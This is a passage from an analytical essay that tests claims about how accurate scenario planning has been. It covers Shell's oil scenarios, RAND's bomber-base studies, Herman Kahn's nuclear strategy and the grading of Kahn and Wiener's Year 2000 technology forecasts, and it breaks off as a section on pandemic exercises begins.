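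In January 1977 the planners expected solar cells to be the only alternative to oil whose costs would fall steeply, perhaps to a tenth of their 1985 level by 2000. They expected solar power to have no major impact before the first few decades of the twenty-first century. Before 2000, costs fell more slowly than predicted, but the planners were about right on when solar power would matter. This is one of the best forecasts in the record, yet hardly anyone mentions it, perhaps because no sudden crisis confirmed it.

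### The Iranian revolution

Shell says in its anniversary booklet that scenarios helped it anticipate the oil shock of 1979. Evidence for this claim appears in the planners' June 1978 book on the next five years, which mentioned a political "accident", such as a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. Seven months later the Shah fled Iran, and by 1980 the price of oil had more than doubled.

The mention came before the event, but it named two countries, and the Shah fell to a mass uprising with strikes in the oilfields, not to a coup. Jefferson says the passage began as a hunch he had on a flight in March 1976, that opposition to the Shah would eventually overthrow him. He cites no paper from that time, and says only one colleague on the scenario team, Hans DuMoulin, agreed with him. If his memory is right, the sentence in the 1978 book records a view that most of the team had rejected.

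DuMoulin and another Shell analyst, John Eyre, published an article on energy scenarios in April 1979, which Jefferson describes as hinting at trouble ahead. Its opening, quoted in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), dates the writing to October 1978. DuMoulin and Eyre reported that energy was in potential surplus and that the sense of urgency seemed to have gone. They then described three possibilities for the next oil crisis: a mirage, a series of small crises or an abrupt fall in supply. These cover nearly everything that could have happened, and the Shah had already fallen by the time the article appeared.

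Jefferson blames Wack and Newland, calling them "incorrigible optimists" who took too little notice of instability in the Middle East and did not prepare soon enough for the later fall in oil prices. In his account, at least three colleagues gave more pessimistic assessments for five years, and others at Shell ignored them or accepted them late. He was evidently one of the three and wants credit for it, which is a reason to discount his charge somewhat. Jimmy Davidson, the former head of planning, agreed in a 2011 email that the scenarios were "not a one man show", which supports Jefferson's complaint about credit but not his complaint about foresight. Wack and Newland's preference for the Belle Epoque scenario in 1974 is better evidence for his charge.

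### Hard Times and the oil sale of 1981

In April 1979 Jefferson moved to Shell's European organisation in The Hague, which issued a scenario called "Hard Times" that November. He says it described a sharp rise in the oil price, an eventual fall and then a modest recovery. Prices did collapse at the end of 1985 and begin to recover in the third quarter of 1986. This was a good forecast for a time when prices were still rising, but its accuracy is hard to judge because Jefferson does not say how far or by when prices fell in the scenario.

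Shell's central planners used the same name, "Hard Times", in March 1981 for work that Andersson describes as largely about Western countries suffering from government deficits, political intervention and slow decisions. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom were Shell economists, date the first global scenarios with a sharp fall in the oil price to 1982. The 1984 set included "Next Wave", in which oil could drop to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. Crude averaged roughly $14 in 1986 and $18 in 1987, so this scenario was much closer to the outcome than anything in the planners' January 1973 book. It was less accurate about the cause. The planners stressed tighter credit and the American budget deficit, but the immediate trigger was Saudi Arabia's refusal to keep cutting its output to support the price.

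According to a popular story in management writing, Shell acted on such a warning much earlier, selling its surplus oil in 1981 before prices fell, while other oil companies were stockpiling. Confirming this would require stock levels for Shell and its rivals, the dates of the sales and a document connecting them to a scenario. Jefferson was well placed to know, since his job from 1979 was to appraise short-term oil supplies and prices for Shell in Europe. He describes several decisions of the 1980s that he thinks scenarios improved, but he does not mention a sale of surplus oil among them.

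The events he does recall from 1981 suggest the opposite. Senior managers were encouraging Shell's refining planners to find reasons to expand, and he used "Hard Times" to talk them out of it, so the company was not united in expecting a glut. Shell's traders may still have sold oil that year, but perhaps only because stocks were high and demand was weak. Until somebody finds the records, the story should not count as evidence. The refinery decision is a better example of a useful scenario, although that account also depends on his memory, and he takes credit for the decision.

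### The Soviet Union and other later claims

Shell's booklet also credits the scenarios with helping the company anticipate the decline and collapse of the Soviet Union. The best dated evidence is a 1982 scenario called "Devolution", in which, as Cornelius and colleagues summarise it, Central and Eastern Europe would open up gradually because it needed technology and consumer goods. The planners wrote this three years before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and they deserve credit for getting the direction right and giving a sensible reason.

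But anticipating a gradual opening is different from anticipating a collapse, because a Soviet Union that had opened gradually might have survived. Cornelius and colleagues describe the gradual opening in "Devolution" and, within a few pages, list the Soviet collapse among the changes Shell anticipated. The scenarios closest to the collapse do not support the claim that Shell anticipated it. In October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall fell, the planners issued "Global Mercantilism" and "Sustainable World", which Jefferson distinguishes by whether economic or environmental concerns would come first. He mentions the Soviet break-up only with the 1992 scenarios, which the team wrote after it had happened.

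Vecchiato defends Shell's scenarios on Russia on the grounds that they changed what managers believed. He argues that Shell therefore noticed and reacted to changes in the Russian energy market faster than other foreign companies, even though the scenarios had not included those changes. In 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia, and it remained the only one for almost a decade. This is the kind of benefit Wack said he wanted. It is less clear whether this benefit was worth having, because Shell withdrew from Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

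Shell's authors disagree about some of the other successes. According to the 2013 booklet, scenarios had prepared the company for the effects of terrorism and globalisation. In 2005, however, Cornelius and colleagues had listed the new scale of terrorism, the backlash against globalisation and the rise of China among the developments that the team had missed or underestimated. Both 1998 scenarios had assumed that markets would keep opening, but violent protests disrupted the world trade talks in Seattle soon afterwards. In a video on the company's website, Napier Collyns, a member of Wack's original team, admits that even the most interesting scenarios of ten or fifteen years earlier had not really considered how companies have since developed oil and gas. He was talking about shale, which transformed Shell's industry.

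### From the weakest major to one of the strongest

The largest claim is that scenarios raised Shell from the weakest of the seven big oil companies to one of the strongest. The starting point is doubtful because Shell was already the second largest by sales in the early 1970s, behind Exxon, so "weakest" can only refer to its profitability or prospects.

Shell did well over the next two decades, but so did Exxon, which stayed at or near the top without any comparable legend about its scenarios. Some of Shell's rise in the rankings came from its rivals' misfortunes. The company that became Chevron took over Gulf in 1984, and Texaco filed for bankruptcy in 1987 after losing a lawsuit over its purchase of Getty Oil. Shell's higher profits after 1973 prove little by themselves, since the embargo brought oil companies in general what Andersson calls "spectacular profits".

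Even a real climb from last place would be weak evidence that scenarios helped Shell. If the order of seven companies reshuffled by chance over twenty years, the one that started last would have a two in seven chance, or 29%, of finishing first or second. A fair test would compare returns on capital before and after 1973 at companies that used scenarios and companies that did not. That would be hard to arrange because Shell was not the only company using them. The Hudson Institute worked with many of the largest multinationals, and Fosbrook writes that Shell's executives became interested partly because Exxon was already studying the institute's conclusions. General Electric began experimenting with scenarios in 1967 and, as Fosbrook notes, lost market share steeply in the 1980s. Shell's success is no better proof that scenarios work than General Electric's losses are that scenarios ruin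 companies.

### How the story spread

The first two published accounts of Shell's scenarios did not present Wack as a visionary, and Fosbrook points out that neither mentions him. DuMoulin and Eyre's article, which Harvard Business Review had turned down, treated scenarios as a way of coping with uncertain growth and oil supply. In 1980 the Review published a lecture by André Bénard, a Shell managing director, who thought scenarios were better than forecasts at making people think about the future. Collyns, by then working on Shell's public relations in New York, arranged for the Review to publish Wack's own two articles in 1985.

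Collyns and Peter Schwartz, who had led the scenario team after Wack, then helped found Global Business Network, a consultancy that sold scenario planning to large companies. In the late 1980s Harriet Rubin, an editor at Doubleday, was starting a line of business books about unconventional thinkers. Collyns suggested Wack to her, and she commissioned the journalist Art Kleiner to write about him. Kleiner's 1989 article, "Consequential Heresies", portrayed Wack as a heretic who had changed corporate planning from within. Global Business Network reprinted the article for its clients.

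According to Fosbrook, Kleiner later ghostwrote several of the books from which managers learned the story. He reworked the manuscript of Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), in which Shell's scenarios lead to "fortunes". He also ghostwrote Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991) and *The Living Company* (1997), by the Shell planner Arie de Geus. Under his own name he told the story again in *The Age of Heretics* and in his 2003 profile of Wack. One writer, who also belonged to the consultancy, had therefore worked on every version, though a manager who had read them all might reasonably have thought that several independent authors had confirmed the story.

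The story may still be true. Kleiner interviewed Wack at length, and Schwartz and de Geus had worked at Shell. But the later versions add much less evidence than a reader might expect from their number, and some embellish the details. Wack told Kleiner that the "remarkable people" he liked to consult were acute and unconventional observers, with "nothing mystic" about them. Later writers nevertheless traced the phrase to the mystic George Gurdjieff, whose meetings Wack had attended in wartime Paris.

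The consultants' own record received less publicity. Fosbrook writes that Global Business Network profited heavily from the technology boom of the 1990s and failed to foresee the boom's collapse in 2000. Monitor Group, which bought the consultancy, later went bankrupt.

Shell's website calls its scenarios one of many inputs to its strategy and "absolutely not predictions". Yet its head of scenarios told EarthSky that they had helped the company understand the oil price problems of the 1970s "in advance". In October 2026 Abdelwahed and colleagues explained their scenario program with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, in which they modelled the actors and events on the 1973 embargo. They acknowledge this and add that Shell's real scenarios were about oil supply and producers' revenues, not war, but a reader who skips that note could easily conclude that Shell had foreseen a war.

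### Did the scenarios change anything?

Fosbrook considers any direct connection between the scenarios and better strategy or higher profits "questionable". Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who both worked at Shell, concede in their book *The Essence of Scenarios* that the evidence of a direct link to strategy is "circumstantial, at best". They also report that some employees learned no more from the scenarios than from the Financial Times, that others blamed the scenarios for wasting large sums, and that Shell almost closed the scenario function at least three times.

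Turnbull, who worked from Wack's papers, welcomes Fosbrook's account of how the legend grew, but sees evidence of real influence in the investments Shell made after Newland's first warning in 1967. Besides the stake in Gulf's nuclear business, Shell invested in nuclear reprocessing, uranium enrichment, fuel cells, South African coal mines and the mining group Billiton.

This is good evidence that executives listened to their planners, but weaker evidence for scenarios. The policy began four years before Wack joined the planners in London, and Fosbrook notes that diversification was already gaining favour in the 1960s. The archive may also be biased towards the planners, since Collyns and Wilkinson donated the collection that holds Wack's papers.

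Turnbull and Fosbrook disagree less than they seem to, because a company can follow its planners' advice and still lose money. Turnbull is probably right that the planners had influence, and Fosbrook is right that nobody has shown that this influence made Shell richer. Jefferson says the scenarios had a major influence on refining and chemicals, mainly by curbing unjustified enthusiasm for heavy investment. Proof may be scarce because decisions not to build plants leave few records. Although Jefferson is one of Wack's harshest critics, he calls Shell's ability to think in alternative futures "a huge advantage".

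Turnbull's evidence is stronger for the British government, because two offices studied the same problem and only one had close ties to Shell. In 1973 the Department of Trade and Industry still expected oil prices to fall, while Victor Rothschild's think tank, where several former and seconded Shell employees worked, warned of a crisis. The disagreement worried Heath, so he arranged a private briefing, at which Rothschild told ministers to enter "the world of futurology".

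Shell's people may have mattered as much as its scenarios. In Turnbull's chronology, a briefing that Rothschild wrote in November 1971 contained an annotated version of the arguments in Shell's Pink Book, but Shell did not issue the Pink Book until May 1973. Rothschild may have been using earlier Shell papers that made the same case.

It is harder to show that the advice changed what the government did. Ian Read, on loan from Shell to the think tank, studied how Britain could save energy. A Treasury economist objected that charging the full cost of electricity would raise inflation and upset the government's spending plans, and many of the replies from other departments were disappointing. Read's first draft conceded that saving energy offered "no solution to the immediate crisis". Turnbull thinks the idea mattered more in the long run, because the argument that market prices would save energy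 outlasted Heath's government and became one of the justifications for privatising Britain's state-owned energy industries. If he is right, Shell's planners helped to change British policy with an argument about prices and regulation whose merits did not depend on the embargo.

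## Herman Kahn's nuclear strategy and his forecasts for 2000

Shell's planners took the idea of scenarios from Herman Kahn, who had developed it to think about nuclear war. His reputation for foresight rests on his work as both a strategist and a futurist. The wars he described never happened, so those scenarios can't be checked against outcomes. He and Anthony Wiener also published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000, and several people have since graded its accuracy.

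### Scenarios for a war without precedent

Kahn joined RAND, which did research for the US Air Force, in 1947 as a 25-year-old mathematical physicist. He became an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability by running a random process many times. For example, a person can estimate the chance of winning at solitaire by playing a thousand games and counting the wins, instead of working through every possible shuffle. But as Fosbrook describes, Kahn came to distrust how analysts used such tools. In the mid-1950s he and his colleague Irwin Mann warned against "modelism", an attachment to idealised models at the expense of real problems. They also distinguished statistical uncertainty, which mathematics could handle, from "real uncertainty", which no amount of computing could remove because it came from people's differing assumptions and aims, such as how they valued civilian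 and military lives.

Kahn thought scenarios could help with this because the writer had to account for every step and for what each side could have done instead. Someone describing a war that starts in Berlin, for instance, has to say who fires first and why the other side does not back down, details that abstract arguments about deterrence can omit. Kahn believed that a specific guess was often better than a blank, even if the guess later proved seriously wrong, because a blank tends to stop people thinking. This claim is about how people reason, so it could be true even if no scenario ever resembled a real event.

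In 1960 Kahn published the 668-page *On Thermonuclear War*, in which he argued that a nuclear war could happen and that a country could survive one. The next year he left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute. Fosbrook quotes an assistant to the Secretary of Defense who said the department had been "living off the intellectual capital accumulated by Herman Kahn". The remark shows how much officials admired Kahn, but it includes no example of a decision he changed.

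Kahn may have influenced the policy that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced in 1962, under which the United States would try to spare Soviet cities at the start of a nuclear war. Kahn had argued for fighting in this limited way, but so had several of his RAND colleagues, and one of them, William Kaufmann, advised McNamara directly. McNamara soon returned to stressing the threat of massive retaliation. Kahn probably helped make limited nuclear war a respectable subject in Washington, but it is very hard to separate his influence from his colleagues', or the influence of his scenarios from that of his other arguments.

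### The bomber bases

RAND's best-documented success came from people other than Kahn and did not depend on scenarios. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to study its bomber bases, and a group led by Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, did the work. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) looked ahead to the bomber force of 1956–1961. Under the plan they started from, about 1,600 medium bombers and reconnaissance versions would make up most of the force. These aircraft would mostly wait at bases in the United States and move to about 70 overseas bases once war began.

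Bombers based close to the Soviet Union have a shorter flight to their targets, but the enemy can also reach them more quickly. The analysts therefore considered together each base's distance from its targets, from good entry points through Soviet defences, from its supplies, and from the places where the enemy could launch an attack on it. They then compared the cost and striking power of different systems. If the bombers operated from overseas bases, most of the force would probably be seriously damaged on the ground. Flying from the United States and refuelling only in the air would be safer, but the tankers would cost so much that total striking power would fall drastically. The best system kept the bombers in the United States and had them land overseas only briefly to refuel.

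RAND's influence on the Air Force is harder to establish than the quality of its analysis. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force's programme already had many elements of their preferred system and was "moving even closer" to it. They linked the changes to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile. A sceptic could conclude that RAND had recommended what the Air Force was already doing.

The dates allow a more favourable explanation. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the sequel to the bases study, the analysts had summarised their results by March 1953 and briefed them widely to the Air Force. The full report came out more than a year later, in April 1954, so those briefings may have caused some of the movement it describes. An Air Force committee also assessed RAND's work in September 1953. Its report, along with minutes and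 construction orders from those years, would be the best evidence of which changes the Air Force had decided on before it heard from RAND.

The study recommended that the Air Force bring its bombers home but still refuel them at bases abroad. In RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter had to assure a critic that he regarded such bases as "indispensable".

Wohlstetter and his colleague Fred Hoffman (1954) also warned, in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might be able to build one by the end of the decade. The Soviets first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 and had a few in service by about 1960. This was a good forecast, and they deserve extra credit for it because it limited the value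 of their own recent work.

A fuller test of RAND's influence would involve recommendations like those in the 1956 sequel, which proposed some fifty measures at a cost of about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The sequel also criticised high-level war games in which the Soviet Union devastated the United States but American bombers still hit back. These reassuring results depended on an assumption the players could not test, because the designers had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance. A sensible enemy would have tried to reduce that warning by flying around or under the radar.

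The Air Force did not take all of this advice. RAND wanted shelters to protect bombers from missiles, and thought the alternatives relied on unrealistic estimates of how many aircraft could take off in the few minutes available. The Air Force instead kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and never built blast shelters for its B-52s. A list of all fifty measures, showing which the Air Force adopted and why, would be far more informative than the story of the bases alone.

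RAND's own histories do not provide such a list. In *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a 2021 RAND review, Vick and Ashby found 264 RAND reports on attacking and defending air bases, a count they consider nearly complete. They conclude that RAND identified some threats and solutions well before its sponsors did. Their summary lists RAND's contributions in each period but does not list the recommendations that the Air Force rejected or regretted. The essays that RAND published for the fiftieth anniversary of its Air Force work celebrate "creative leaps" and state that they are not a comprehensive history.

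### The missile gap and fallout shelters

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. At the end of 1957 American intelligence thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians usually put the real number at four.

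RAND's 1956 report was not the source of this mistake. It gave 1960–1961 as the date by which the Soviet Union would have intercontinental missiles, which was about right, and by its own account it generally assumed weaker Soviet forces than the intelligence estimates did. But it also suggested that those estimates might be too low, because intelligence had previously understated Soviet progress on nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. That inference was reasonable, but it soon failed. Forecasters whose estimates have been too low several times may overcorrect, as they did in the late 1950s.

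The error weakens the case for urgency more than the case for protecting the bombers. RAND argued that counting each side's missiles or aircraft was beside the point, because one bomb could destroy many aircraft on an unprotected base. That was true whatever the size of the Soviet force. But four launchers could not have destroyed bombers spread over dozens of bases, and the Soviet Union also built far fewer long-range bombers than American intelligence had expected. The danger was real but came later than RAND feared, so its proposals were a sensible precaution against the larger Soviet forces of the late 1960s.

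Satellites settled the question of the missile gap within four years, but nobody can grade Kahn's claims about civil defence. They were conditional forecasts of what would happen in a nuclear war, and there was no such war. In *On Thermonuclear War* he argued that shelters, evacuation and stockpiles could greatly reduce deaths and speed up the recovery. He included a table that matched deaths to the time the economy would need to recover, from one year after 2 million deaths to a century after 160 million.

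The table also gives an impression of precision about something no country had experienced. Kahn left out the possibility that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting, which scientists began to study seriously only in the 1980s. They still dispute how severe this effect would be, but it could mean that Kahn's recovery times were much too short.

In July 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked Congress for money to find and stock fallout shelters. Congress agreed but cut his later requests heavily, and public interest faded. Kahn was one of many people who had called for shelters, and the programme never came close to what he wanted. People who remember him for thinking clearly about nuclear war rarely mention that the government mostly did not adopt one of his main practical proposals.

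### Credit for a war that did not happen

Peace was quite likely even if the strategists' advice made no difference, although the absence of nuclear war seems to favour them because they set out to prevent one. If the risk of nuclear war without RAND's advice had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 37 years from the start of 1955 to the end of 1991 would have been about 69%.

| Effect of the advice | Yearly risk of war | Chance of 37 years without one |
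|---|---|---|
| It halved the risk | 0.5% | 83% |
| It made no difference | 1% | 69% |
| It doubled the risk | 2% | 47% |

Peace was only 1.2 times as likely with helpful advice as with useless advice, and about 1.5 times as likely with useless advice as with harmful advice. These ratios are higher if the underlying danger was greater. If the risk without the advice was 3% a year, the chance of peace was 32% with useless advice and 57% with advice that halved the risk, which raises the first ratio to 1.8. But nobody knows how large the danger was, and people who already credit the strategists are likely to assume it was large.

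Survivorship bias also applies literally here, because if deterrence had failed completely, few people would have survived to write histories of why it failed.

The same outcome can also support a case against RAND. In *A Litany of Horrors*, a review of Alex Abella's history of RAND, Chalmers Johnson says Abella agrees with the historian John Lewis Gaddis that RAND had concocted an "unnecessary Cold War", which gave the Soviet empire another thirty years of life. This claim is no easier to test than the claim that RAND kept the peace, because both depend on what would have happened without RAND.

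Documents from the other side could be better evidence. RAND's 1956 report gives an example from the Second World War, based on research by Roberta Wohlstetter. On 26 November 1941, American officers concluded that a Japanese attack was improbable because it would be too dangerous for Japan. Knowing some of Japan's plans made them more confident. But Japanese planners had been arguing since April about whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most thought the odds were against them, and they decided to attack anyway. A historian with only the American documents might have inferred in November 1941 that the risk was deterring Japan.

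The most useful documents for the Cold War would be Soviet military assessments from the 1950s and early 1960s, many of which are still closed. RAND would deserve considerable credit if Soviet planners had once thought a surprise attack on American bombers promising and later rejected it because too many bombers would survive. It would deserve much less credit if the planners had never seriously considered an attack, or had rejected one because even a handful of surviving bombers could destroy Moscow.

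American records could test another of RAND's arguments. Its analysts believed that a large but unprotected bomber force would be dangerous in a crisis, because the Soviet Union could win by striking first and would have a strong reason to try. A protected force would let both sides wait. Minutes from the Berlin and Cuban crises might show whether American leaders felt able to delay because they trusted the bombers to survive. Such evidence would connect the advice to a decision without a guess at how likely war had been.

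### One hundred innovations by 2000

In the mid-1960s Kahn turned from studying war to forecasting the more distant future. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences created a Commission on the Year 2000 in 1965, under the sociologist Daniel Bell, and it asked Kahn to compile likely and possible developments as a starting point. He and Wiener published the result in 1967 as *The Year 2000*.

Most of the book describes possible futures rather than making forecasts. Kahn and Wiener identified 13 long-term trends, such as population growth and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, and extended them into a "surprise-free" projection. They then varied this projection to describe worlds that were more integrated, more inward-looking or in greater disarray. They warned that the surprise-free projection could be the most probable of a thousand possibilities and still have less than a 1% chance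 of happening.

Fosbrook mentions that one variation considered what would happen if NATO collapsed. The Warsaw Pact collapsed instead. According to National Journal's *False Prophets* (1999), Kahn had assumed that the Soviet Union would last until at least 2000. Given the authors' warnings, neither point proves that they made a failed prediction. But a government that used these worlds to plan for the 1990s would have been poorly prepared.

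The book's technology lists are easier to grade. Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations they called "very likely" in the last third of the century, 25 that were less likely but important, and ten radical possibilities they did not expect by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the 100 innovations. The panel judged fewer than half to be both good forecasts and on time. The share was about 80% in computers and communications, and no more than about half in any other field.

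*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright assessed the forecasts. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each one from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 a prediction that might still come true, 4 a mistake and 5 a baffling mistake. Albright averaged the scores and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower, a standard that about 45% of the forecasts met.

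The scale mixes two questions, whether the innovation arrived and how impressive the prediction was. Under this rule, a single dissenter could make an obvious prediction fail, while a bold one had more room for disagreement. If seven reviewers gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed, although seven of them thought it had come true. If four reviewers gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, the average was exactly 2 and it passed, although half the panel thought it had not happened yet. Nobody outside the study can tell how much this affected the total without the individual scores, which Muehlhauser did not have either.

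Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and each improvement made new uses affordable, which paid for further improvements. This is plausible, and Fye (2013) also found computer forecasts more accurate in another collection, though the reason was not clear from the data. But Albright developed his explanation after seeing which trends had lasted. Airliners had also become much faster over the previous decades, and in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a collection of the commission's early work, Bell expected supersonic transport to bring the world closer together. Kahn and Wiener thought that fast-breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, would be widely built in the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone who had backed every strong technological trend in 1967 would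 have been right about computers but wrong about supersonic transport and breeder reactors. A fair test of Albright's rule would require listing the trends that looked strong in 1967, regardless of what happened next, and counting how many continued.

### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Muehlhauser mainly criticizes Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that for each innovation on their main list, a responsible person could argue that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree in "about 90-95 per cent" of cases. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would arrive, they did very poorly, since about 45 did. In experiments on general knowledge, untrained people who say they are 90% sure are typically right 70–80% of the time.

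The sentence could also mean that they thought 90–95% of the innovations were individually likely, with a probability of perhaps 65–90% each. Muehlhauser rejects this reading because of how they describe the list of 25 less likely innovations. They call these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was more likely than everything on this one, they must have given each of the 100 a probability above 83%.

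That argument is clever, but it relies heavily on a loosely written sentence. Kahn and Wiener may only have meant that the second list was less likely on the whole. Even on that milder reading, they were overconfident. If each innovation had a 65% chance, about 65 should have arrived, and a result as low as 45 would be extremely unlikely if the forecasts were independent. But they were not independent. A single change, such as a loss of public support for nuclear power, could defeat several forecasts at once, so a bad result is less surprising than the calculation suggests. Kahn and Wiener were probably too confident, but nobody can say by exactly how much.

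Overconfident forecasters can still have skill. If 45% of a bold list of forecasts came true over 33 years, that might be impressive if other experts at the time had expected only 20% to come true, and poor if they had expected 60%. Muehlhauser points out that nobody recorded such expectations for these 100 items. In a later review, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he concluded that Albright's study and similar ones all had many limitations.

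Comparing the book's three lists could partly substitute for the missing baseline. If Kahn and Wiener could tell likely innovations from unlikely ones, the main list should have come true at a higher rate than the list of 25, and the ten radical possibilities at the lowest rate. A panel could test this by grading the items without knowing which list each came from. Even if Kahn and Wiener ranked the possibilities well, their stated confidence could still have been too high.

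### How the wording changes the grade

The panel's result surprised Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, because he and his colleagues had scored about 67% on their own forecasts. He graded the 100 innovations himself, trying to be strict, and found that 49% had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close. Leonard Richardson checked 135 predictions from the book more informally and found 27 hits and 22 partial hits.

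| Grader | Predictions graded | Clear hits | Partial or near hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright's panel | 100 | about 45% | no separate count |
| Hines | 100 | 49% | 25% |
| Richardson | 135 | 20% | 16% |

Richardson's percentages do not contradict the others, because they cover a different set of predictions. He presumably graded all 135 items in the book's three lists, including ten possibilities that Kahn and Wiener did not expect to happen. It would be unfair to count the absence of those ten as failures. But the different sets cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 27 of Richardson's clear hits came from the main list of 100, Hines accepted 49 from that list, so the two must have applied different standards to the same predictions.

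The panel's four best-rated forecasts show how this can happen. "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" is specific and easy to check, and by 2000 millions of homes had a satellite dish. "Pervasive business use of computers" also came true, but large companies were already using computers in 1967, so the forecast was less daring. Another forecast was for inexpensive, high-capacity communication worldwide and locally, for homes as well as businesses, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". This described networks built on optical fibre remarkably well. But most homes with an internet connection in 2000 still used a slow telephone modem, so a strict grader could say that high capacity had reached businesses but not yet homes.

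The remaining forecast in the top four predicted "multiple applications" for lasers and masers, the microwave equivalent of lasers. It listed sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and destruction. By 2000, lasers were routinely used for several of these purposes, but they were not transmitting useful amounts of power, and laser weapons were still experimental. The forecast is clearly correct if "multiple" means several of the listed uses, as the panel evidently assumed, but wrong if it means all of them.

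Wording could also lower a forecast's rating. One of the worst-rated forecasts was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and other purposes. A literal reader could call it correct. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, including attempts to dig canals and reservoirs, and the United States tried to release natural gas in this way. The panel probably took the forecast to mean that such explosions would become an accepted technique, which they never did. That interpretation is fair, but stricter than the one that helped the forecast about lasers.

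Two more of the four worst-rated items were human hibernation for hours or days and human hibernation for months or years. If the short version was impossible, the long one was too, so the panel marked Kahn and Wiener down twice for one mistake. Their forecast of new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills, by contrast, could hardly fail, because some new exercise method will appear in almost any period of 33 years. The panel disagreed widely about how to rate it.

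Muehlhauser noticed that the reviewers agreed most about forecasts with a clear meaning. Clear forecasts are therefore more useful even when they are wrong, because people can agree that they were wrong and try to find out why. Hines also blames the differences between grades on fine distinctions in wording. In an earlier article, *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), he admits that when clients ask futurists about their record, futurists often respond at first by steering the conversation away from accuracy, and many clients politely ask again.

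### Japan and the forecasts people remember

Kahn's most famous economic forecast, made in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), was that Japan would become a power comparable to the United States and the Soviet Union. He expected Japan to pass the United States in income per person by about 1990 and probably to match it in total output by about 2000. He also expected Japan to seek nuclear weapons.

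Kahn correctly predicted that Japan would become much more important when many Americans still thought of it mainly as a source of cheap goods. Whether his forecast about income per person was right depends on how income is measured. At market exchange rates, Japan was slightly ahead of the United States in 1990. But prices were much higher in Japan, and Americans could still buy clearly more with their incomes. Japan's total output in 2000 was about half that of the United States, and the country has never built nuclear weapons.

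The forecast of equal output looks like a simple extrapolation. In 1970 the Japanese economy was about a fifth the size of the American one. If Japan had kept growing by about 10% a year and the United States by about 4%, the two would have been equal after roughly 29 years. But Japan's growth slowed to about half its earlier rate after 1973 and almost stopped in the 1990s. Kahn saw something important that others had missed, but he assumed that an exceptional period of growth would last for another generation. His book's reputation depended heavily on when people judged it, because it would have seemed prescient in the late 1980s but seemed badly mistaken by 2000.

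Kahn and Wiener sensibly argued that slow, large-scale trends were easier to project than unique political events, but even a national population can be hard to project. National Journal reports that in 1967 the US Census Bureau projected a 2000 population of between 282.6 million and 361.4 million. The 2000 census counted 281.4 million, just below the bottom of that very wide range.

The December 1999 National Journal article first credits Kahn with predicting widespread use of computers, lasers, pagers, video recorders, satellite television and organ transplants by 2000. Two paragraphs later, it lists human hibernation, control of the weather and possibly the elimination of arthritis, none of which had happened. The article as a whole presents his mixed record fairly, but anyone who quoted only the earlier passage could make it look like a list of successes without writing anything false.

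The article exaggerates one of Kahn's errors. It says he wrote in 1967 that as many as 50 countries "might have access" to nuclear weapons by the 1990s, and that he was "off by 42". The forecast was too alarming, but "might" makes 50 an upper limit rather than a best guess, and "access" is vague. West Germany, one of the countries he named, had no nuclear weapons of its own but already had aircraft and crews prepared to deliver American ones stored on its territory.

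In his 1967 introduction to *Daedalus*, Bell complained that people forgot the predicted gadgets that never appeared, and he thought no reliable method of forecasting existed, even for technology. His own predictions followed much the same pattern as Kahn's. He expected great advances in extending human life and possibly control of the weather, neither of which had arrived by 2000. He also expected a national computer network that would let people use libraries and order goods from home, though he imagined only tens of thousands of terminals. His example of a forgotten failure was a newspaper that would come out of the television set. Millions of people were reading newspapers on a screen by 2000, so a generous grader might now count it as partly correct.

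## Pandemic warnings before Covid-19

Unlike Herman Kahn, the planners of pandemic exercises could compare their scenarios with a real event. Between 2016 and 2019, officials and experts in Britain and the United States rehearsed severe pandemics in at least four large exercises. From 2020, many people described these exercises as warnings that governments had ignored. That description combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that some pandemic would come, that it would resemble Covid-19, and that the warnings improved the response.

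### Some pandemic was always likely

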